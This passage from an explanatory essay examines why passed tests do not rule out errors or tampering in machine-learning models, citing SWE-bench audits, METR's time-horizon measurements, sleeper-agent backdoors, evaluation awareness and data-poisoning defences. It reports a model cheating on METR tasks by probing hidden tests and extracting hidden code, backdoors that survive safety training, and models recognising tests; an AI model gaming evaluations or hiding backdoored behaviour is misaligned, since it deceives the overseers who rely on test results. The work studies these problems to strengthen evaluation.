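An expert judges plausibility by past cases, so she may mistake a real discovery for an error. In the hospital example, a doctor may reject a correct diagnosis of a disease she has never seen. A second doctor with the same training may reject it for the same reason, so a vote among experts may not help.

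Unlike a fixed test, experts can ask for reasons and change their minds. This makes them useful for checking the other testing methods, and OpenAI used them for this in 2026.

### A test that failed correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that many AI developers used to measure their models' progress. Each problem comes from a real fault in open-source software that a programmer has already fixed. The model gets a description of the fault and the old code, and has to write a fix. It passes only if the resulting code passes every hidden test.

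The tests in SWE-bench Verified resemble an auditor's prepared transactions, but each was written to check one particular fix, and a fault can have many correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, each reviewed by at least six experienced engineers. It found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject working solutions.

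In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI's detailed account describes all 59.4% more loosely, as problems with serious defects in the tests or the description.

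The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked them because o3, one of its older models, had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts, and flawed problems are more common in a group selected this way. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

The same tests also accepted answers that didn't deserve to pass. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these problems, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's published history. An engineer who understood the fault but had never seen the official fix would probably have failed. So the test could reject a legitimate unusual solution and accept a remembered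 one. This can happen without any tampering, because the problems and their fixes had been on the internet for years.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public problems are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points to a model's score, so at least 10 points of the top score came from broken problems.

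Two reviews of this benchmark didn't fully agree. Engineers judged 249 problems to be broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. They differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the other review in 4.1%. It seems harder to notice when a test has accepted bad work than when it has rejected good work.

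### A model that interfered with its own test

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, faced a harder version of this problem in June 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long human experts typically need. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, however long the model itself spends on it.

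As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR has people complete most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. With *t* for the human time, *h* for the horizon and *β* for the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

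When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the model's chance of success is one half. To find *h* reliably, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them. It has few very long tasks and considers any result above 16 hours unreliable.

METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. A pass obtained this way is a manipulated output. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

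METR then had to decide how to score the runs in which it had found cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for tasks it did not solve honestly. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task without the shortcut. Discarding the runs avoids both errors but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

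METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Both are also partial oracles, with the usual weaknesses. A real leap in ability would also have looked like an error when compared with the trend. The other scores came from the company whose model METR was testing, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions.

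In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A task like this has no hidden answer for a model to copy, but its score depends entirely on human judgement.

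The choice of scoring rule can also affect which model looks best. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. The probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. If two models differ that much, counting cheating as success could rank the one that cheats more above the other.

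METR could identify some of the cheating because a model that works on a task for hours leaves a record of the commands it ran and the files it opened. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious steps in these runs, and several people then review the results. The bank has no such record for its fraud model, which turns a payment into a score in a fraction of a second through calculations on numbers that nobody at the bank can interpret.

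## What a passed test does not rule out

Suppose the bank has solved its labelling problem, so that every payment in its held-out test set has a correct label, and the new version of the fraud model classifies all 10,000 correctly. Even this result, which is better than any real bank should expect, leaves room for errors and much more room for manipulation.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the share of all payments on which the model fails, and suppose the bank draws its test payments at random. The model gets any one of them right with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A perfect score becomes less likely as *p* grows. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, statisticians look for the *p* at which such a score would have only a 5% chance:

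(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After *n* random tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

For 10,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. The bank handles 100,000 payments a day, so a perfect score on those tests is compatible with up to 30 failures a day.

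Drug companies face the same problem when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule of three in such cases, and medical writers have discussed it since 1975. The rule also applies to subgroups, but gives much weaker assurance there. If only 50 of the bank's 10,000 test payments came from construction firms, the upper bound for those firms is 3/50, or 6%, though the true rate may be far lower. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says that anyone who reads "no events" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The bank's test looks for wrong verdicts but doesn't check whether any were manipulated.

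A backdoor's trigger can be far rarer than the failure rates this bound rules out. Suppose it occurs by accident in one payment in a billion. The chance that 10,000 random test payments include it is about one in 100,000. The bank would have to test three billion random payments, or 82 years of business, to have a 95% chance of including the trigger.

The rule of three limits the failure rate on inputs drawn at random from the same source as the test. Among such inputs, the trigger would turn up by accident only once in about 27 years, which would hardly matter. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every payment she sends. The failure rate on her payments can then be 100% while the rate on everyone else's is practically zero.

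### Equal scores, different models

A test score also doesn't determine which model the bank has. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. The procedure selects only for the score, so which of these models it produces depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, including the initial weights.

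Their simplest example is an epidemic. Each infected person infects *β* others a day at first and stays infectious for *D* days, so early case numbers grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*. The early data determine only this difference, not *β* and *D* separately. The rate is 0.2 both when *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when *β* = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first and less than 5% in the second. More early data of the same kind can't show which is right.

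D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet with the same data and code, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, the models averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over 20 times the spread. A model's score on the standard test didn't predict its score on the pixelated images, so choosing the model with the best standard score would not have helped.

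The researchers found a similar pattern in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared ten versions that again differed only in random elements of training. Performance varied more between versions on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

The seed also affects individual verdicts, and the analyst has to judge one. On the ordinary ImageNet test, pairs of the 50 models disagreed on an average of 16% of the images, even though the models' overall scores were nearly the same. The bank's monthly retraining may change the seed as well as the data. The new version may therefore have given the €480,000 payment a low score and cleared it by chance, rather than because of a discovery or tampering.

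The analyst can check this by having the bank retrain this month's version ten times with different seeds. If some clear the payment and others hold it, the verdict depends on chance and deserves little trust. If all ten clear it, the cause is probably something they share, such as the training data, which may or may not be poisoned. If only the version in use clears it, someone may have edited its weights after training, though an unlucky seed could have the same effect.

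Later research has measured how many individual cases depend on the seed. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 models for each of 20 combinations of a medical image collection and a network type. In 19 combinations, no model was statistically distinguishable from the best one, and in the other, only two were. Yet the models gave conflicting diagnoses for 1.2% of cases in the most stable combination and 50% in the least stable. A case counted as conflicting if even one of the 50 models gave a different diagnosis from the rest.

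Lockfisch and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. A fraud model with an error rate of 0.5% would then disagree with a second, independently trained model on about 500 of the day's 100,000 payments, even if there were no attacker and no new pattern to learn. The rule is rough, since the ImageNet models were wrong on 24% of images but disagreed on only 16%.

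The problem is more serious in some settings than in others. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studies models that estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, concludes that disagreement between models may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because severity depends on how much the models' predictions overlap, not on how many models there are. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends that providers of high-risk systems look for other, equally accurate models and tell their customers where the predictions conflict.

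Lockfisch and colleagues propose running several models and referring a case to an expert when the models disagree. This would catch verdicts that depend on the seed. It would miss cases that all the models get wrong, which also occurred in the researchers' data. Like the comparison of two versions, it would miss poisoning that affects all the models.

### Conditional behaviour that survived safety training

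Unlike chance differences between models, backdoors are deliberate. Hubinger and colleagues planted some in language models for the 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts that the planted behaviour was deceptive and that they tried to remove it with the standard safety methods of the time: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer; supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers; and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The backdoors survived all three.

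Adversarial training made matters worse, because the models kept the behaviour and learned to hide it better. A developer who then tested such a model would see fewer failures and might conclude that the training had worked.

The experiment shows that a deliberately installed backdoor can persist. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats this result as a lower bound on the difficulty of removing deception that arises by itself. That doesn't follow, since behaviour that nobody installed might be easier or harder to remove.

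Researchers have since found that testers can do better with access to a model's internal processing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites work in which simple classifiers trained on the internal signals of models like Hubinger's detected the backdoored behaviour. Researchers don't yet know whether this would also work on deceptive models that have had adversarial training.

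### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use needs no separate trigger, because the test conditions can serve as one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can do this, using 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked the model a few questions, such as whether the interaction served a practical task or measured the model's performance.

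The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

Li, Ochwang'i and their co-authors treat these figures as an upper bound, because a model may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked. They also assume the models answered honestly, and a model that hid its suspicions would score below its true ability. Their records of real use come from public sources and may differ from what any company's customers send.

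A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared how often models complied with requests when they believed they were being observed and when they didn't. Only five of 25 models had a gap above 1%. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite other experiments in which changing the internal signals connected with recognising tests also changed safety-relevant behaviour. Because recognition can affect behaviour but doesn't always, a good test result from a model that recognises tests is weaker evidence, but not worthless.

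The bank's fraud model cannot recognize a test, but an attacker can still hide a manipulation from one. All the payments in a held-out set were made in the past. If the model receives the date of each payment, an attacker who can edit the weights could install a trigger that requires a date after the new version's release. No payment in the test could then activate the trigger, however many the bank includes.

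### Validation covers one version

Each of these results applies to one fixed set of weights. The bank's perfect score in June is evidence only about the version it used in June. By July the bank is running a new version, which it has to test too. If a system adjusts its weights after every payment, the version that passed the test is out of use as soon as the next payment arrives.

Fresh test data doesn't help if it comes from a tampered source. D'Amour and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which developers pick the held-out set at random from the same pool as the training data. Suppose one in 10,000 payments in that pool is a small, genuine one that a fraudster made with the odd reference format. A test set of 10,000 payments will then contain about one of them. It is correctly labelled "genuine" and the poisoned model approves it, so the bank counts a payment that carries the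 trigger as a correct result.

The bank could test the model on payments from before the fraudster started. She would not have influenced those, but they would not contain the trigger either, so the model would pass again. To expose the backdoor, the test needs fraudulent payments with the odd format, and so far only the fraudster has thought of sending them.

*Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules*, by Esche, Ho and colleagues, describes the rules for software in measuring instruments from the perspective of Germany's national metrology institute. European law requires instruments such as taximeters to identify their software and keep evidence of any intervention. The usual technique is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the software. Changing even one bit of the software changes the hash. Under the European guidance, a device that learns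 in the field therefore gets a new hash each time it learns, and each new hash requires a new conformity assessment.

The International Organization of Legal Metrology, which writes model rules for such devices, proposed a workaround in 2023. The manufacturer records the structure of the network, computes a hash of its weights after each round of learning and stores the weights themselves outside the device. The device can then stay in use without a new certificate. If someone later disputes a measurement, an inspector can retrieve the weights that produced it and check whether that version was fit for use.

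This gives inspectors a reliable history, but they have to do the checking. The method requires white-box access, and each update adds to the storage needed, at about 93 megabytes per version for the small network that Esche and colleagues tried. A hash shows that the weights changed, but not whether the change was a slight improvement or a replacement of the whole network.

Esche and colleagues therefore tested an alternative that needs only inputs and outputs. They trained a network to sort pictures of vehicles into cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles, as a speed camera might, and then trained a second network to predict the first one's answers. The second network raises a warning if its accuracy falls more than 3% below its starting level. Otherwise it keeps learning from the first network's new answers.

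The monitor detected a swap to a network trained for a different task, because its accuracy fell below 40%. It gave no warning when the original network was retrained in small steps, or when it was replaced entirely with a larger one that did the same job. It would probably also miss a gradual replacement, since it would adapt along the way. For a speed camera, this tolerance is partly deliberate, because the monitor is meant to allow harmless updates. But it would also miss a backdoor that changes one answer in a billion, because its accuracy would stay the same.

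The bank can combine this history of versions with its tests by hashing the weights when a version passes and checking every day that the hash still matches. It will then notice any later edit to the weights, but, like rescoring old payments, this can't expose a backdoor that was already there.

### Stress tests and targeted searches

Testers can address much of this by choosing inputs for a purpose instead of at random. D'Amour and colleagues recommend such tests, which they call stress tests, and describe three kinds. The bank could compute its model's accuracy separately for each group of customers. It could run the model on payments that differ systematically from the training data, such as those from a country it has just entered. Or it could change one feature of a payment and see how the score changes, as the analyst did when she rewrote the reference.

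Testing a specific suspicion can be far more efficient than testing at random. Suppose the analyst suspects that the trigger is in the reference line, and lists the 2,000 formats that customers use. She puts each format into five payments that the model held, which takes 10,000 queries. If the trigger is one of those formats, she is certain to try it, while 10,000 random payments would have had a one in 100,000 chance of including it.

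This efficiency depends on assumptions about the trigger. It has to be in the reference line and on her list. It has to work in the payments she chose, and its effect has to be one she would notice. If the trigger also requires an amount ending in 37 cents, she would have to combine 2,000 formats with 100 endings, which turns her 10,000 queries into a million. A fast fraud model can handle that many, but each further condition multiplies the number again, and she can only test conditions she has thought of.

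Researchers have built such combined triggers in experiments. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes language models with planted behaviour that depended on the subject of a conversation, and in one case on two conditions at once. To confine the behaviour to the exact condition, the training data included near misses, in which the condition almost held and the model behaved normally. According to the paper, a coarse check of the output could easily miss the planted behaviour.

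Success on one stress test is also weak evidence of success on another. Among D'Amour's 50 image models, those that coped best with one kind of image damage were not reliably the best at coping with another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined models for which one can prove that small changes to an input won't change the answer, and tested whether the seeds that did best on one test set also did best on a second. The correlation between results on the two sets was at least 0.966 for handwritten digits, but fell as low as 0.311 for Mars Frost, another image collection.

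Like other tests, a targeted search goes out of date, and how fast depends on what has changed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small language models and measured which of several thousand manipulative prompts got past each model's safety training. When two models shared their initial training (pretraining) and differed only in the random order of examples in the later safety training, their weaknesses correlated at 0.984, and the attack that worked best on one was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs. When two models had the same data but separate pretraining runs, the correlation fell to 0.811, and the best attack was the same in only 27% of pairs. A bank that trains its model from scratch every month should therefore be wary of relying on last month's list of weaknesses, although the study covered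 language models, not fraud models.

Access to the training data would remove much of the guesswork about where to look. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI system that could inspect the data identified the exact phrase that switched off a model's safety training. Without the phrase, the model had behaved about as safely as the original model. But about half of the 12,000 training examples contained the phrase, while the bank's fraudster needs only a few hundred payments among several years of honest ones.

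## Planted patterns and natural features in training data

Suppose the bank gives its analyst the training data, and she finds 300 payments with the odd reference format among 100 million. All 300 are legitimate payments, correctly labelled "genuine". A fraudster may have planted them to poison the model, or they may come from builders who share an accounting program.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that an investigator can't tell from the training data alone whether a pattern was planted or occurs naturally. To decide, she has to assume something about honest data or about how attackers behave.

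### A trigger is a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues use "feature" to mean any property that an input either has or lacks, such as cat ears in a photograph. By this definition, a trigger is also a feature. The training procedure has no information about who put a pattern in the data.

Natural data also contain features that are rare but strongly predict a label. One such feature in ImageNet is a tennis ball. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a small tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make a model predict "tennis ball". The ball works as a trigger would, even though nobody had tampered with the training data. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had the same effect on models trained on CIFAR-10.

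A planted feature can look just as natural. Khaddaj and colleagues generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs. Each altered picture kept its correct label and simply showed a cat in a hat, but a model trained on these data leaned towards "cat" whenever the researchers added a hat to a picture of something else.

They conclude that finding planted triggers is ill-defined without further assumptions. A detector that flags the hats because they are rare and push the model towards one answer should flag the tennis balls for the same reason.

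This is an argument from examples, not a proof, although cryptographers have proved related results for certain specially built backdoors. The examples show that some triggers, though not all, can pass for natural features. If 500 photographs have the same red square in the same corner, anyone who knows what cameras produce will be suspicious. That suspicion relies on an assumption about the data, as Khaddaj and colleagues would point out, but the assumption is very safe. Their conclusion matters most where the assumptions are less safe.

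### What existing detectors assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the four kinds of assumption they make. They focus mainly on how an attacker can get around each assumption. The analyst also needs to know which legitimate payments a defence relying on each assumption would discard.

Many defences rely on poisoned examples forming a separate group in the model's internal representations. An attacker who knows this can design examples that blend in. Legitimate examples can also form a separate group, as the payments of the bank's new construction firms might, and a detector that removes the outlying group would then delete those payments.

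Other defences assume that the trigger has a certain form, usually that it is small. Such a defence misses large triggers, such as hats, and can flag small features that are legitimate. For example, a single letter in a payment reference might mark salaries, and a model would be right to rely on it.

One can also assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones. This assumption fails for clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example keeps its correct label, as the fraudster's 300 payments do. It also risks treating honest exceptions as poisoned. If most large first payments to new suppliers are fraudulent, a builder's genuine ones contradict that pattern, and learning from them may make the model slightly less accurate for everyone else.

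The remaining defences assume that the model can work well enough using only features that appear in more examples than an attacker could plant. One method trains separate models on separate portions of the data and takes a vote of their predictions. If the bank trained 1,000 models this way, the fraudster's 300 payments could reach at most 300 of them, and the other 700 would outvote those if they agreed. The method doesn't flag anything, so it raises no false alarms. But 300 honest payments for cranes would also reach at most 300 models, and what those models learned from the payments would be outvoted too.

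### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in equally many examples. They link this assumption to the attack's success.

To define strength, they start with a feature's support, which is the set of training examples that have the feature. The odd reference format has a support of 300 payments. They then measure the model's output on an example by its margin, the model's score for the labelled answer minus its highest score for any other answer. The output function *g(k)* is the average margin on examples with the feature when the training data contain exactly *k* examples with it, not counting the one being scored. Strength is the gain from one more example:

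s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose the margin for "genuine" on odd-format payments averages −2 when the training data contain no such payments and 4 when they contain 300. The margin rises by 6 in total, an average of 0.02 per added payment, so the strength must reach at least 0.02 somewhere between 0 and 300 payments. An effective backdoor always produces this kind of rise, because its trigger must work after the poisoning but not before.

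Khaddaj and colleagues tested the idea on eight attacks that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the training images, with each subset usually containing half of the images. They then estimated how the presence of each training image changed a model's margin on every other image. Images that share a strong feature raise each other's margins, so the researchers searched for groups of images in which this effect was largest.

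Khaddaj and colleagues first checked the assumption, using their knowledge of which images they had poisoned. The estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in seven attacks, but only 0.61 in the eighth. That attack had poisoned 5% of the images, and even a random half of the data contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. When they trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUROC rose to 0.99.

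The search did less well without that knowledge, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.96, but it was still accurate enough for a working defence. Khaddaj and colleagues deleted the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in one attack) and retrained the models. The share of images with the trigger that the models classified correctly rose from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

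In some attacks, most of the deleted images were clean. Where only 1.5% of the images were poisoned, at least 85% of the deleted ones must have been clean. A competing method by Jin, Sun and Rinard, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help with clean ones, did better on triggered images in six of the eight attacks. It did worse in the other two, which left every label correct. The assumption is weakest for attacks of that kind.

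A more basic problem for the analyst is that the definition of strength also fits legitimate features. Khaddaj and colleagues' example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, because a few more pictures of it quickly improve the model's accuracy on that breed. A legitimate discovery would look the same. The researchers answer that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to flag the planted one instead. This is a good answer for someone who wants a model that is hard to exploit, but it doesn't help the analyst find out whether anybody tampered with the data.

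### Backdoors that nobody planted

Examples like tennis balls and antlers matter more if such weaknesses are common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for similar weaknesses in 56 models downloaded from the internet and assumed to be clean. They searched for a fixed change that would push many inputs towards one wrong answer while leaving each input recognisable to a person.

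Researchers found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model they tested. In one image model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the model to misclassify about 94% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as the same thing. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6%. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip the result for 90% of the test reviews.

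The count includes some easy cases, such as a type of trigger that replaces half the picture with half of another. Tao and colleagues are not surprised that this changes the model's answer. They also had to search for the triggers by computer, using the models' weights, so a casual user would rarely find one by chance.

They trace most natural backdoors to the training data. Triggers they built using three models usually worked on models with other designs, often more than 70% of the time, as long as those models had learned from the same data. This supports Khaddaj and colleagues' view that a trigger is a feature a model learns from data in the ordinary way.

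Tao and colleagues also found an exception, a known attack whose trigger very slightly warps the lines of an image. On 20 ordinary CIFAR-10 models, the closest natural equivalent worked only 32% of the time on average, and they conclude that this type of backdoor does not occur in the wild. A strong backdoor of this type would therefore be good evidence of tampering. In general, a trigger is better evidence of tampering when its type rarely arises naturally.

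### Separating planted from natural triggers

Natural backdoors cause false alarms in scanners, which are programs that search a finished model for triggers. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tries to remove these false alarms. Its idea is that a natural trigger shares features with its target class, the class it makes the model predict. For example, a tiny patch made an ordinary model mistake 78% of hummingbirds for juncos, and under magnification the patch showed a junco's eye and beak. A planted trigger, such as a purple polygon, need not resemble the target class.

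EX-RAY tests whether a trigger found by a scanner is natural by comparing two sets of the model's internal signals. The first is the smallest set that separates hummingbirds from juncos, so that swapping those signals between the two birds also swaps the model's answers. The second is the smallest set that separates hummingbirds with the trigger from hummingbirds without it, found in the same way. If the two sets overlap heavily, EX-RAY classes the trigger as natural. The method needs white-box access and a few clean examples of each class.

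Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY on models from TrojAI, a competition run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In one test, a scanner called ABS flagged 254 of 276 models with planted polygon triggers (92%), but also 218 of 552 clean models (39%). Adding EX-RAY reduced these counts to 198 (72%) and 19 (3.4%). Across all their main tests, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms, but also up to 30% of the correct detections.

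This improvement shows that the two kinds of trigger often differ in practice. But a third of the models in that test had planted backdoors. If only 1 in 100 downloaded models had one, about 2% of the alarms from ABS alone would be true, and about 17% with EX-RAY added.

The errors also fit Khaddaj and colleagues' argument. In one missed case, the two classes were traffic signs that differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, and the planted trigger happened to be a red polygon. The trigger looked natural because it used a real difference between the classes. An attacker could choose such a trigger on purpose.

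Liu and colleagues also tested EX-RAY against a stronger attack, training a model so that images with the trigger produced nearly the same internal signals as genuine images of the target class. EX-RAY still detected the backdoored model, but at higher attack strengths it also flagged more of the 20 clean models, up to 65%. At that strength, the attack also lowered the backdoored model's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

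Whether EX-RAY classes a feature as natural also depends on which examples its user supplies as clean. For instance, nobody planted the ruler in the skin-cancer model's training pictures, and it did separate malignant from harmless growths there. EX-RAY would probably class the ruler as natural if the clean examples came from the same collection, but it might class it as planted if they came from a clinic that doesn't photograph rulers.

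### The cost of deleting rare examples

Even if the analyst can't tell where the 300 payments came from, deleting every pattern as rare as this one could make the model less accurate. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) explains why. Many kinds of case are individually rare but common together, and a model can learn each kind only from its few examples. The training data don't show which rare examples are flukes and which represent a kind that will recur, so a model may have to fit them all to reach the best accuracy.

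Suppose 5% of the bank's payments belong to rare kinds with about 300 examples each. The 100 million training payments then include about 16,700 rare kinds, and the fraudster has added one more. Deleting every rare kind would remove her trigger, but it would also remove the model's only examples of kinds that make up 5,000 payments a day.

The loss would be smaller if the model could handle a rare kind using what it learned from common ones. For example, a builder's payment for a crane may look enough like his payment for a digger that the model can handle it too. Deletion does the most harm when the rare kind breaks the general pattern, which is when the bank most needs a learned model. Khaddaj and colleagues cite Feldman for this reason when they doubt that a model can rely on common features alone.

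A planted pattern can be very rare in the training data and still work. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that include a model's weights. The largest model had more than 20 times as much clean training data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

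The backdoor tested here made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may need more documents. They did not test models above 13 billion parameters, try to detect the poison, or check whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. So the figure of 250 documents may not apply to other attacks or to a fraud model. But if the required number stays roughly constant as the data grow, the attacker's share of the data shrinks. A rule that checks only patterns above a certain share will then miss the planted pattern, and lowering that threshold puts more rare but legitimate kinds of data at risk of deletion.

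### Comparing suspects with confirmed poison

Researchers were still working on this problem in autumn 2026. *TraceGuard* (2026) argues that attackers can learn to suppress a property once a defence treats it as a sign of poisoning, so it looks for properties that an attack can't lose without becoming much weaker. Khaddaj and colleagues chose feature strength for a similar reason.

Another approach is to give the detector both clean and poisoned examples. Clean examples show only what normal data look like, so a detector that relies on them alone has to treat every deviation as suspect, as Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAGE*. Their method also uses examples that an investigator has confirmed as poisoned. It compares each remaining training example with both groups, gives the most weight to the most similar examples, and removes the training example if the poisoned ones account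 for at least half of the total weight.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 with 22 checked images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. The data contained 500 poisoned images designed to make the model misclassify one particular picture. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average in every setting while deleting less than 2% of the training data. Between 35% and 51% of the deleted images were clean.

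SAGE did less well against backdoors, though it still weakened them. Across four attacks, the share of triggered images that the model misclassified as the attacker intended fell from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, Han and colleagues tried one attack, and SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images.

The choice of clean examples had a large effect on false alarms. In one comparison, SAGE wrongly removed about 200 images when the clean examples included every class, and 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues picked them at random. This suggests that the bank should check at least a few payments from builders before using such a detector on them, but with 16,700 rare kinds, it can't check a few of each.

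Han and colleagues also compared SAGE with EPIC, a method that drops isolated examples without using any checked ones. Against one attack, EPIC deleted about 40% of the training images but caught fewer than 100 of the 500 poisoned ones. The resulting model was only about two points less accurate than the one SAGE produced. This small difference is weak evidence against Feldman, because all ten classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common and average accuracy there is a poor measure of what happens to rare kinds.

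SAGE can extend a finding from two poisoned examples to 500, but it can't help with the analyst's 300 payments until somebody has confirmed that at least one or two of them are poisoned. In the experiments, the confirmed examples came from the same attack as the ones SAGE had to find.

Even experts may find it difficult to spot poisoned images. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. The same study found that several detectors that rely on a clean reference set fail when less than 1% of that set is poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one detector perform worse than guessing.

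### Whether provenance can settle it

One objection to Khaddaj and colleagues is that investigators can check the data's provenance, meaning where each item came from and who has changed it since, instead of relying on its content. For example, nothing in a picture of a cat in a hat proves tampering, but anyone with the original ImageNet files can compare the two versions and see that somebody added the hat.

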